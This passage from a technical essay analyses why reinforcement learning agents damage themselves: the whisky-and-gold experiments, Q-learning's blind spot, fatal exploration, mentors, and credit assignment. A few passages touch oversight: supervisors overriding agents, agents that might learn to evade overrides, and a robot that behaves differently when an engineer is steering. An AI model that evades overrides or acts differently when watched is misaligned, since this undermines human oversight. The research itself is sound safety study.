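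Drinking is a mistake by the standard of the agent's own objective, even with discounting. At the agents' discount factor of 0.99, walking around is worth about 45 points in this example, while drinking is worth about 16 if the drunken route takes exactly 30 steps.

### A setting that makes the mistake disappear

The version of Rainbow that drank was missing one of its usual parts. Rainbow normally learns from $n$-step returns, whose target adds up the rewards from several real steps before it falls back on an estimate:

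$$r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_n+\gamma^n\max_b Q(s_n,b).$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the next $n$ rewards and $s_n$ is the state the agent reaches after them. Leike and colleagues set $n=1$, which gives the Q-learning rule above. They explained that with $n=3$ the agent would quickly learn to avoid the whisky, and they wanted to keep this partly on-policy behaviour out of the comparison.

The example shows why two extra steps can be enough. Suppose the drunk agent stumbles off the flask's cell and back. With $n=3$, the target for drinking is $4-1-1+47=49$ instead of 51. The 47 then falls too, because the three-step targets for the drunken cells also include stumbles. Q-learning valued drinking only five points higher than not drinking, so the preference reverses once wasted steps lower the estimate by more than five points.

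Leike and colleagues disclosed this setting, and it makes sense for comparing two pure update rules. But the agent in the published failure was Rainbow without one of its usual components, so the result is poor evidence that deep reinforcement learning agents in general will drink.

### Intended and executed actions

Leike and colleagues explained their result by the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can estimate the value of one policy while the agent follows another. In their words, such algorithms "learn what is the best policy if it could be followed". Sarsa is on-policy, so it estimates the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its deficiencies. Leike and colleagues asked whether anyone could design off-policy algorithms as robust to limited self-modification as on-policy ones.

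Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that this explanation draws the line in the wrong place. They extended the ordinary Markov decision process by one ingredient, a rule $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$ that gives the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. In the ordinary kind, the agent executes whatever its policy selects, so $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)=\pi(a\mid s)$. For a drunk agent with four possible moves, the rule is

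$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s)=0.1\,\pi(a\mid s)+0.9\times\tfrac14.$$

The policy $\pi$ gives the intended actions, and $P_A$ determines which actions are executed. $P_A$ can also represent worn actuators, a supervisor who overrides the agent, or errors from compressing a policy to fit on cheaper hardware.

In an ordinary decision process, several definitions of the best policy are equivalent. Langlois and Everitt analysed four objectives and showed that these definitions are no longer equivalent when executed actions can differ from intended ones.

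Reward maximisation means finding the policy whose episodes yield the most reward once the effects of any corruption are counted. Evolution strategies do this by trying many policies, scoring each by its total reward and moving towards the better ones, without calculating how much each step contributed.

The other three objectives build up the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of what follows. They have the form

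$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right]$$

and differ in $V(s')$, the value they give the next state. Bellman optimality, which underlies Q-learning, uses the value of the best action there, $\max_b Q(s',b)$. The virtual policy value uses the average value of the actions the policy would select there. The empirical policy value uses the average value of the actions the agent would execute there.

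The corruption rule $P_A$ appears in the last of these but not in Bellman optimality or the virtual policy value. Langlois and Everitt prove that a policy satisfies either of those exactly when it is optimal in a version of the environment without corruption. Such a policy treats every choice as though the agent will carry it out.

The empirical policy value has a smaller flaw. It accounts for corruption at later steps but not at the present one, because the agent picks its next action as if it were sure to execute it. This does no harm at the whisky flask, where the agent is sober when it decides and its actions are corrupted only afterwards. For some corruption rules, the empirical equations have no solution.

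### Why more experience does not help

A learning algorithm does not always arrive at the optimal policy for an equation, so Langlois and Everitt also proved a convergence theorem. If every action occurs infinitely often in every state, and the learning rate shrinks in the usual way, tabular Q-learning converges with probability one to the optimal values of the uncorrupted environment.

The reason is that the program updates its estimate for the executed move, not the intended one. Suppose the agent is drunk and next to the gold, and intends to move right onto it. Nine times in ten, a random move replaces its choice. If the executed move is left, the program updates its estimate for moving left. It updates the estimate for moving right only when the agent went right, and every such move reached the gold. The corruption therefore changes how often the program updates each estimate, but not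 the average outcome the estimate records. Since the target then takes the best estimate in each state, the corruption does not affect the estimates in the limit.

The theorem rules out an exploration failure. An agent that meets its condition has drunk the whisky infinitely often and has tried every move from every cell while drunk. In the example, it still ends up valuing drinking at 51 points, and more training only brings its estimate closer to that number. Langlois and Everitt caution that occasional random moves don't guarantee enough exploration when something modifies the agent's actions, because some actions might be suppressed. Whisky has the opposite effect, since a drunk agent often tries every direction.

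The environment also makes the other ordinary explanations unlikely. The agent's observations show that it is drunk, and the randomness begins as soon as it drinks, so the harm is easy to connect with the flask. Training and testing use the same room. The wrong value persists even in a table with a separate entry for every state and action, so an undersized network is not the cause.

The table predicts 51 points after a drink, while the episodes that follow a drink bring in 25 on average. The Q-learning rule doesn't compare a prediction with the total the agent eventually collects, but a programmer can easily do so from the training logs.

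### Four algorithms and one flask

Langlois and Everitt tested the theory on a smaller version of the room, four cells wide and two high. A random walker soon reaches the gold on a board this small, so they biased the drunken moves away from it. A drunk agent still moved randomly 90% of the time, but each random move had a 40% chance of going left, 40% down, 10% right and 10% up. The state was a single number that encoded the agent's position and whether it had drunk.

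They compared Q-learning with two forms of Sarsa and an evolution strategy. Empirical Sarsa uses the next executed action in its target, as ordinary Sarsa does. Virtual Sarsa samples a fresh action from the policy for its target, regardless of which action the agent executes next. Both versions update the estimate for the action the agent has just executed. Training lasted 100 million steps, with 15 runs for each algorithm.

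| Algorithm | On-policy? | Next action in the learning target | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | The one with the highest estimate | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | A fresh draw from the policy | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | The one the agent executes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | None, since it scores whole episodes | No |

The paper's appendix reports that every run of a given algorithm ended with the same behaviour. It also gives lower counts of runs and steps than the main text.

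On-policy learning does not protect an agent from the whisky. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, since it samples actions from its current policy, but it still drinks. The agents that avoid the whisky are those whose estimates of the future include executed actions. Rainbow with $n=3$ avoids the flask for the same reason. Its target ends in a maximum, but the steps before that maximum are ones the agent executed.

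Neither paper tested a policy-gradient method, such as A2C, on the whisky environment. These methods adjust a policy directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. This is a substantial gap because developers commonly use policy gradients to train language models. If an algorithm learns from the total reward after each drink, the reward lost by drinking should affect what it learns, but how reliably this happens would depend on how the algorithm handles corrupted actions.

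### Recording the intended action

Langlois and Everitt also describe a remedy that keeps Q-learning's maximum. After each step, the program updates its estimate for the action the policy selected, even if the agent took a different one. If the agent chose to move right but moved left, the bad outcome lowers the estimate for choosing right.

From the program's point of view, the whisky then changes how the world responds to a choice. Write $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the chance of reaching $s'$ when the agent really executes $a$. When the agent is drunk and *chooses* $a$, the chance of reaching $s'$ is

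$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=0.1\,P(s'\mid s,a)+0.9\times\tfrac14\sum_b P(s'\mid s,b).$$

This redraws the boundary between agent and environment as in section 1, and Q-learning will find the best policy for the new transition rule as usual. A drunk agent's best choice may still be to head for the gold, but its estimated value now reflects a long, erratic walk. In the example, the value of drinking falls from 51 to 25, below the 46 points for walking around the drink.

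Langlois and Everitt state that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would both learn to avoid the whisky under this arrangement, but they report no run that tried it. The claim has solid mathematical support. In *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018) studied agents that act at random a fixed share of the time. They proved that adding this randomness to a policy gives it the same value as leaving the policy unchanged and building the randomness into the environment. The rate of random actions can vary from state to state, so the result covers an agent that is steady when sober and erratic when drunk.

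The remedy serves the same purpose for Q-learning as Wyeth's recalculation does for AIXI in section 2. It is easier to implement because the program can save each choice as the agent makes it instead of reconstructing it later.

The blind spot in the whisky environment therefore arises only when the program records executed actions and its target assumes that the agent will execute its future choices. Changing either condition removes it there. Empirical Sarsa still records executed actions but changes the assumption about the future. The remedy records chosen actions instead and treats the noise as part of the environment, so the agent makes every choice and the assumption holds.

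The remedy works only if the agent influences the executed action solely through the action it selects in the current state. Whisky meets this condition, as would a loose wheel or a sticky joystick. A supervisor who reads the network's internal activations and blocks the agent when they look suspicious would violate it, because two policies could then select the same action in the same state and get different results. No fixed transition rule could describe what follows from that choice. The state must also show whether the corruption is active, as it does here. Otherwise, the agent faces the same problem of hidden and delayed harm as the parcel robot.

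### Whisky for language models

Two 2026 papers tested language models in the same environment. One of them, *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The instructions described the flask only as an item worth 5 points and did not mention that drinking it would randomise 90% of later moves. Each model wrote out its whole route in advance and kept no memory between attempts.

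With fixed instructions, both models drank in every episode of the final round and scored 1 point. Prompting them to reason step by step made no difference. In another condition, the model reviewed three attempts at a time, with its planned moves and the reward for each, and rewrote its own instructions. After a single review, it switched to a six-step detour, which scores 44, without the danger warnings that Gallego gave another group of agents. The pattern was the same in a text version of the task, in which a coding plugin gives 5 points and then corrupts 90% of the agent's later actions.

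The agents drank early on because they didn't know it was harmful. Nothing in the instructions suggested the harm, and agents with fixed instructions could not use what happened in one attempt to improve the next. They recovered quickly, as Langlois and Everitt's analysis would predict, because the model saw the moves it had *planned* next to the reward for the whole attempt. Its record therefore held its intended actions, and its feedback included the reward lost through the corruption.

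The test was also easier than the original in one respect, because a drunk agent that can't add moves to its plan loses nearly everything, and a loss that large is easy to notice. A score of 1 equals 5 points for the flask minus 1 point for each of four steps, which suggests that the models' short plans ended before the agent reached the gold. The models may also have recognised this well-known test from their training data.

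Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models the whisky and gold grid one step at a time, without explaining the rewards or training them on the task. They describe the task as nearly solved. Average scores ranged from 43.81 for GPT-4.1-mini to 47.87 for GPT-5-mini, and the estimated maximum was about 45.

GPT-5-mini's average score of nearly 48 is suspiciously high. If the detour takes six steps, as in Gallego's version, an agent that avoids the whisky can score at most 44. GPT-5-mini must then have drunk the whisky in many episodes and still walked almost straight to the gold, which an agent whose moves are 90% random would rarely manage. The most likely explanation is that the whisky never affected the models' moves. In the original design, it raises a setting in the agent's exploration routine, and a language model has no such setting unless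 someone adds one. If the whisky had no effect, drinking it was the right choice, and the scores aren't evidence about self-damage.

Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but in other environments. Neither paper uses a modern network to repeat the original comparison between learning rules.

### A blind spot or a bookkeeping choice

The Q-learning agent that drinks the whisky meets section 1's definition of a Cartesian blind spot, because none of the ordinary explanations accounts for its mistake. It would also fail the comparison with a matched external hazard. Suppose the flask were a lever that floods the floor with oil, so that nine in ten moves slide in a random direction. The slipping would happen in the environment, after the program had recorded the agent's choice. Q-learning would learn to avoid the lever, even though the oil would reduce its reward exactly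 as much as the whisky does.

But the oil and the whisky would put the agent through the same sequences of positions and rewards with the same probabilities. They differ only in which action the program records. Leike and colleagues faced this issue in another environment in their suite, where an interruption can override the agent's move. They had to change their code slightly so that Rainbow would learn from the executed move instead of the one it had proposed. With the whisky, the randomness arises inside the agent's own exploration routine, so a program would naturally record the move that routine produces. If the designers had put the same randomness in the code for the room, Rainbow would probably have recorded its intended moves and walked around the flask.

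For the same reason, a robot with damaged wheels may be less prone to this mistake than the flask example suggests. Its controller would normally log the commands it sends, which are its intended actions. The danger is greatest when the damage is in the agent's own software and changes the action after the agent chooses it but before it is logged.

A textbook problem discussed by Shani and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that the mistake is specifically about embeddedness. An agent has to walk past a cliff. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, even though occasional random moves keep sending the agent over. Sarsa learns a path farther from the edge. Nothing damages the agent's controls in this problem. The random moves are exploration that the programmer added, and Q-learning's value estimates assume they will stop. That is often reasonable, because programmers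 usually reduce exploration after training, and the path along the edge is then the best one. With the whisky, the assumption fails because the agent's own action has made its moves more random, and nothing will reduce that randomness before the episode ends.

A defender of the embedded view could fairly reply that recording an executed action as the agent's choice assumes that nothing in the world can come between the two, which is a small instance of the dualistic assumption. This justifies calling the failure a blind spot, but it does not show that trained agents are stuck with it. The designer introduced the assumption and can remove it by changing which action the program stores or by including a few real steps in the learning target.

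The result therefore doesn't fully fit either verdict from section 1. The blind spot is more than a formal artifact, because a trained network did drink the whisky, but it isn't a practical obstacle, since ordinary changes to the algorithm remove it. Designers sometimes want the blind spot when a supervisor will override an agent during training but not afterwards, because an agent that ignores the overrides won't learn to depend on them or evade them.

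The whisky test does not cover damage that happens before the agent chooses an action. Drinking scrambles the agent's moves but leaves its estimates intact, and the effect ends with the episode. If a fault instead overwrote the Q-table, the agent would choose bad actions and execute them as chosen. The intended and executed actions would match, so the program could store either one without revealing the fault. Further learning might repair the table, unless the fault had also damaged the learning process.

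## Ruling out harm the agent never sampled

The whisky agents could drink any number of times because they started each new episode sober. But a robot that destroys itself observes the event at most once, and no robot learns from it unless someone passes that observation to another robot.

### How rarely an agent tries a harmful action

Suppose the parcel robot has four moves and a fifth action that opens the nearest cover. It uses this action to unlock parcel lockers. At the charging point, the nearest cover is the one on its own controller, and opening it causes a fatal short circuit.

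The robot explores by a method that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls $\epsilon$-greedy. With probability $1-\epsilon$ it takes the action it currently rates best, and with probability $\epsilon$ it picks one of its five actions at random. If $\epsilon$ is 5%, the chance that it opens the cover at random on any one visit to the charging point is $0.05/5$, or 1%. The chance that it has never done so after $n$ visits is $0.99^n$, which is still 37% after 100 visits and falls to 1% after about 460. If opening the cover short-circuited the controller only one time in ten, it would take about 4,600 visits to reduce the chance that the harm had never occurred to 1%.

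If 100 such robots each plan to make 100 visits, about 63 will destroy themselves, and the 37 survivors will have no experience of the harm. An engineer who trains the next policy on the survivors' logs will give it no example of a robot opening its own cover.

When a robot isn't exploring, lack of experience alone doesn't make it open the cover; it must also rate the action highly. A neural network produces an estimate for every action, including those it has never tried, and it may carry over a high estimate from the lockers to the charging point. If the mistake were reversible, the robot would get a poor result and lower its estimate, but a fatal mistake prevents this correction.

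### Why thorough explorers get destroyed

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that a sufficiently thorough explorer will almost certainly destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They consider every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from now on, scaled so that the maximum reward for ever is worth 1. An agent with policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment $\nu$,

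$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history so far and $V^*_\nu$ is the best value available from that point. Under this standard, past mistakes don't count against the agent, so a robot lying at the bottom of a stairwell is acting optimally if nothing it could do would help.

The theorem concerns events, such as the agent's destruction. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, and following a fixed computable policy for a set number of steps from there would cause the event with probability at least some fixed $p>0$. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. The "no heaven" assumption is that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1, so the agent cannot get near-maximal reward for ever.

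Under that assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer cause its own destruction. An advanced agent in the real world would normally have many ways to destroy itself, so losing all of them would mean losing most of its other abilities too. The paper proves a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, whose shortfall from optimal performance only has to vanish on average over time.

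Suppose, for contradiction, that the agent tries some policy only a finite number of times in a situation that keeps recurring. Consider a second world that is identical to the real one, except that trying the policy once more brings maximal reward forever. The agent's experience fits both worlds equally well. The second world is also computable, so the agent must approach optimal behaviour there too, which it can't do while it passes up the maximum value of 1. It must therefore keep trying the policy. The same argument applies to every computable policy, including destructive ones. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $p$, its chance of surviving $N$ separate attempts is at most $(1-p)^N$, which tends to zero.

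One of the authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although he knew he might be missing a great deal.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent represents itself. It would also apply to an agent with a perfect model of its own circuits, if that agent could not rule out any computable environment in advance and had to eventually do well in all of them. This supports the readers of Bensinger's dialogue who regarded the anvil as an exploration problem, because it shows that an agent can destroy itself without making any dualistic mistake. But it doesn't show that dualism is harmless, since no amount of exploration would fix the version of AIXI that records executed actions as its own.

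The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI either, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a similar agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 afterwards. If the agent starts with even odds that the date never comes and discounts at 0.9, trying the second action immediately raises its expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the date will never come rises to about 99%. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most 0.46, which is less than the first action's 0.5, so the agent stops trying.

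Trained networks are not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long it takes before an agent is destroyed. The sampling arithmetic is therefore a better way to judge the danger for the parcel robot.

### Leaving the exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its next action. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero.

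Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten board. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave one point with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. An agent that entered ten unknown cells therefore had at best about a one in nine chance of avoiding every trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7% of its steps.

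Mentee predictably did better than agents without a mentor, since its mentor knew every trap. More interestingly, it also beat that mentor, which wandered at random, and needed little help to do so. Mentee's guarantee covers only exploration, so it could still enter a trap while acting on its own mistaken beliefs. The traps were also external hazards, so agents with no blind spot would have faced the same danger.

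Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of why an agent needs outside help in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. If one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. They prove that an agent can learn safely without resets if it can ask a mentor and apply what it learns to similar states. Its average loss per step relative to the mentor tends to zero, as does its rate of asking. The bound on the loss weakens exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a state.

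Without a mentor, an agent might protect itself by declining to act. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied a setting where abstaining scores zero, while acting scores at most one point but can lose any amount. In the worst case, an algorithm that always acts in the first round has an infinite expected loss. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would score above zero. Designing exploration that guarantees stability, safety and efficient learning together remains an open problem, according to the survey *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026).

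### A robot that learned by breaking

An agent can make only one fatal observation per life, but experimenters can give it a new life after each death. Leike and colleagues did this in their island navigation environment, where a robot that isn't waterproof has to reach a goal. If the robot enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. The agent receives its distance from the nearest water, which it could use to stay dry throughout training.

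Rainbow and A2C both solved the task, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm could treat the distance as a safety limit, so neither used it. Rainbow started with completely random moves and reduced them to 1% over 900,000 of its one million training steps. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, so each agent had at least 10,000 of them, and it started every one with an intact robot.

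Neither agent had a built-in model of its own body, yet both learned to stop destroying it, so the early breakages look like an exploration problem. But the water never reached the agent's network, stored experience or learning program, all of which carried over to the next episode. The test shows that an agent can learn to protect its simulated body, but not whether it can learn to avoid damaging the system that does the learning.

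### Counting, forcing and repeating the harm

To rule out an exploration failure, an experimenter can start by counting how often the agent took the harmful action, including only occasions when the harm had time to appear. If the agent sees camera images, the experimenter also has to decide which situations to treat as the same, and the network may group them differently. Even an accurate low count proves little, because a robot with a severe blind spot would also have a count of one if its first mistake destroyed it. A high count is informative if the agent keeps harming itself anyway.

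In forced exposure, the experimenter overrides the robot and makes it step on the controller tile, say, 500 times, letting each fault run its course. The robot is also forced onto the conveyor tile, the matched external hazard from section 1, the same number of times. If the robot then avoids only the conveyor tile, the number of samples can't explain the difference.

Overrides can also cause problems. The program must log forced steps the same way for both tiles, or the experimenter will introduce the recording difference that caused Q-learning's error in section 3. On-policy algorithms assume that the agent's own policy generated the data, so forced steps can bias what they learn unless the program corrects for them. If the robot can detect the override, it may learn that the tile is dangerous only when an engineer is steering. Unannounced overrides at random times make that less likely.

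Resets allow repeated exposure to fatal harm, as on the island, but the robot can learn from that harm only if a record of it survives. If the damage wipes the robot's memory, an earlier backup will contain no record of what happened. The experimenter can keep a separate log and train the restored robot on it, but a robot working alone would have no such log. The program must also treat destruction as the end of an episode. If it treats the reset as an ordinary step, the estimated value of destruction will include rewards earned after the reset, and the robot may learn to destroy itself as a quick way back to the start. Plaut and colleagues object that methods that depend on resets assume away the irreversible errors that matter most in high-stakes settings.

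Demonstrations avoid the damage. A careful demonstrator never steps on the controller tile, so a robot that copies the demonstrations may avoid the tile without learning that it is dangerous. The experimenter can check for this by adding a harmless tile that the demonstrator also avoids. A robot that avoids both is probably just copying. Showing the robot another machine's breakdown provides evidence of harm, but the robot must infer that the same could happen to its own controller. A robot that fails to make that inference might still learn from damage to itself.

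### Giving two agents the same data

Suppose an experimenter compares two learning rules, one of which should have a blind spot. If each agent gathers its own data, the one that steps on the tile more often will also see more faults. Training both on the same log removes this difference but introduces another problem, which *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) examines in detail.

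The idea comes from a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who coupled two young animals so that both received the same visual input but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. In the machine version, an active agent plays a game and a passive agent learns from the active agent's data. Both use Double-DQN with the same network design and train on identical batches in the same order, but they start from different random weights.

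Across 57 Atari video games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for its twin. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Ostrovski and colleagues also copied a trained agent exactly, froze the original and trained the copy on data the original kept generating. Although the copy started with the same policy that generated the data, its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

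They traced the failure mainly to gaps in the data and how networks estimate values in those gaps. The active agent rarely takes actions it considers poor, so the passive agent sees few examples of them and can easily overestimate their value. Once the passive agent acts on such an estimate, it reaches situations that the data doesn't cover well. The active agent can correct the same error by trying the action. The passive agent improved when the active agent made more random moves, but got worse with additional training on the same data.

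Q-learning builds its value estimates on other estimates, which made the errors larger but did not cause them. When the passive agent used the active agent's learning targets, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but the performance gap shrank only a little. The collapse also occurred when the copied agent learned directly from the total rewards that followed each action.

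A passive agent that steps on the controller tile may therefore be guessing the value of a move missing from a careful robot's log. The conveyor tile is again a useful comparison, because equally large gaps in the log should cause similar errors for both tiles. The experimenter should also train a passive copy of the agent that collected the data, to measure how much performance drops when only control over the data changes. On a small board, storing the values in a table avoids errors from guessing across gaps, provided the log covers every action well enough.

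Letting the passive agent collect some of its own data also works. In the games, most of the difference disappeared when the agent collected 10% to 20% of its training data itself, and all of it disappeared when the agent collected half. But the two agents then have different data, so the experimenter has to check again that both saw the harm equally often.

### Experience the agent had but did not use

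An agent can also have good experience of its own and fail to learn from it. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compares the best episodes an agent generated during training with the average performance of its learned policy. A small difference suggests that the agent needs better experience. A large one suggests that it isn't making use of the experience it has. For comparisons across games, the paper uses

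$$\frac{V^{\text{best}}-V^{\text{learned}}}{V^{\text{best}}-V^{\text{initial}}},$$

where $V^{\text{best}}$ is the average return of the top 5% of episodes, and the other terms are the average returns of the learned and initial policies. A score of 0 means that the learned policy matches the agent's best experience, and a score of 1 means that it has not improved at all.

Berseth tested DQN and PPO, a common policy-gradient method, with four random seeds. On five Atari games chosen to represent the full set, the score was about 0.68, so the agents achieved only about a third of the improvement that their best episodes showed to be possible. Across the experiments, the best experience was typically two to three times as good as the learned policy. The two differed little on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task that current algorithms handle well.

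Some of the gap could be luck. If episode returns follow a bell curve, the top 5% average about two standard deviations above the mean. A policy that averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 50 would then have a "best experience" of about 203, even if it had nothing left to learn. Berseth acknowledged that the measure may overestimate what is achievable. He also checked it in games without chance events, where an agent can repeat its best run exactly, and still found large gaps. In one of these, a simplified Breakout, switching off the learned policy's random moves brought it close to the top 5%, so exploration noise explained much of that gap.

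An experimenter could similarly sort the parcel robot's training episodes by whether it stepped on the controller tile and compare their total rewards. If the episodes in which it stayed off the tile earned clearly more under otherwise similar conditions, the robot had the experience it needed to learn to avoid the tile. If it keeps stepping on the tile anyway, the problem lies in how it learns from that experience, though this could still be an ordinary training failure.

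Encouraging more exploration would not settle the matter. When Berseth added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, the agents' returns improved, but their best experience improved more, so the gap between the two widened. Larger networks also widened it. A robot that keeps damaging itself after its designers add an exploration bonus may therefore have the same trouble using its experience as these game-playing agents, whose own machinery was never at risk.

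## Ruling out delayed harm and lost memory

The parcel robot may keep repeating a harm even after an experimenter has made it experience that harm hundreds of times. This could happen without a Cartesian blind spot. The loss may come so late that the robot's objective gives it little weight. The robot may give the loss its full weight but fail to trace it to the tile. Or it may have learned to avoid the tile and later forgotten.

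### A loss too distant to matter

Suppose a tile pays 5 points at once and causes a single loss of 50 points $d$ steps later. A perfect agent should step on it whenever $5 > 50\gamma^d$, which means

$$d>\frac{\ln 10}{-\ln\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, such an agent accepts the harm once $d$ exceeds 229. The limit is 2,301 at 0.999 and 21 at 0.9. At 0.99, raising the loss to 500 points only doubles the limit, to 458 steps. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, a master's thesis at the University of Kentucky, notes that the destruction of the universe, if far enough in the future, lowers the agent's return less than passing up a single Cheeto now.

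The experimenter should do this calculation before training anything, using the discount rate in the training code and the actual bonus, loss and delay. If the harm comes later than the limit, the agent's stepping on the tile is not evidence that it failed to learn.

### Memory and credit assignment

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that an agent can value distant outcomes and still fail to learn what causes them. One standard tool for learning from delayed rewards is the eligibility trace, a fading record of recent states and actions. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, the program uses the trace to spread the correction over earlier steps. At every step, the program multiplies each action's trace by $\gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a decay rate that the designer sets.

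With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, a loss of 50 points that is 100 steps away counts for about 45 points in the objective. But by the time the loss arrives, the trace of the action that caused it has shrunk to about one forty-thousandth of its original size. Value estimates can also carry the loss back one step at a time over many episodes, but only if the steps in between look different from those of a healthy run, and the parcel robot's steps look the same.

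Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, gave separate definitions of memory length and credit-assignment length. Write $h$ for everything the agent has observed and done so far, and $h^{(n)}$ for the last $n$ steps of it. A task's reward memory length is the smallest $n$ for which the most recent $n$ steps predict the next reward as well as the full history does:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid h^{(n)},a]=\mathbb{E}[r\mid h,a]\quad\text{for every } h \text{ and } a.$$

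The transition memory length is the same quantity for the next observation. Ni and colleagues prove that some optimal policy needs no more history than the larger of these two lengths.

Credit-assignment length looks forward. It is the number of steps of reward one has to add up before the best action starts to beat the others. Let $G_n^\pi(h,a)$ be the expected discounted reward over the next $n$ steps if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then follows policy $\pi$. If $a^*$ is the action with the highest long-run value, the length is

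$$c(h;\pi)=\min\{\,n : G_n^\pi(h,a^*)>G_n^\pi(h,a')\ \text{for every worse action } a'\,\}.$$

The figure for a whole task is the largest value that occurs under an optimal policy. If there are several optimal policies, the figure is the smallest of their largest values.

On the parcel robot's original tile, the fault begins after 20 steps, but the credit-assignment length is 33 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the lost half points take that long to exceed the five-point bonus, and only then does staying off the tile score higher. The right policy needs no memory, since the robot only has to stay off the tile whenever it sees it, though memory could help the robot work out why its moves have started to go wrong.

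### Tests that separate the two

Ni and colleagues built two mazes that differ by a single cell. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts at one end of a long corridor, where it sees a cue that shows which way to turn at the other end. It loses a little reward whenever it falls behind, so it soon learns to walk straight down the corridor, and the only difficulty is remembering the cue. The memory length is the whole episode and the credit-assignment length is 1. The Active T-Maze places the cue one step to the left of the start. The agent must first step away from the goal to see it, and this step makes no difference to its reward until the last step of the episode, so both lengths equal the whole episode.

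They trained agents with Double-DQN, using either an LSTM, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, or a small transformer, which can look back directly at every earlier step. In the passive maze, the transformer recalled the cue after 1,500 steps, while the LSTM began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250.

The transformer's memory was good enough in the passive maze, and its scores in the active maze showed that it was reaching the junction, so credit assignment is the likely bottleneck. The transformer beat the LSTM at lengths of around 100, but adding layers did not extend the advantage to long delays. Its memory was also less impressive in a similar test with images, where it did little better than the one-in-three success rate of an agent with no memory.

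DeepMind's earlier *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes a set of small diagnostic tasks known as bsuite. In the memory length task, the agent sees one of two symbols on the first step and must report it on the last, 1 to 100 steps later. In umbrella length, only the first decision matters, and a long chain of distracting variables follows it. Ni and colleagues estimate that this task needs only one step of memory but credit assignment across the whole episode. The discounting chain task exposes problems with the discounting horizon.

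A recurrent agent did well on memory length up to 30 steps and was essentially guessing beyond that. Osband and colleagues could explain the sharp cut-off, because their program passed learning signals back through only 30 steps. A plain DQN with no memory failed the memory tasks but did quite well on credit assignment. The recurrent agent generally did worse than DQN on everything except memory. An agent can therefore be stronger in either ability and weaker in the other. (The suite's own appendix labels its memory tasks as tests of credit assignment, which suggests how easily people confuse the two.)

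### Progress since 2023

Agents' memory is much better now than in Ni and colleagues' experiments. Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov's *ELMUR* (2025) gave each layer of a transformer a small external memory and reached a 100% success rate in T-Maze corridors up to a million steps long. In *Beyond Sliding Windows*, Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to decide which old observation to discard whenever a new one arrives. With room for two observations, it learned in a corridor of length 16 and could then handle one of length one million.

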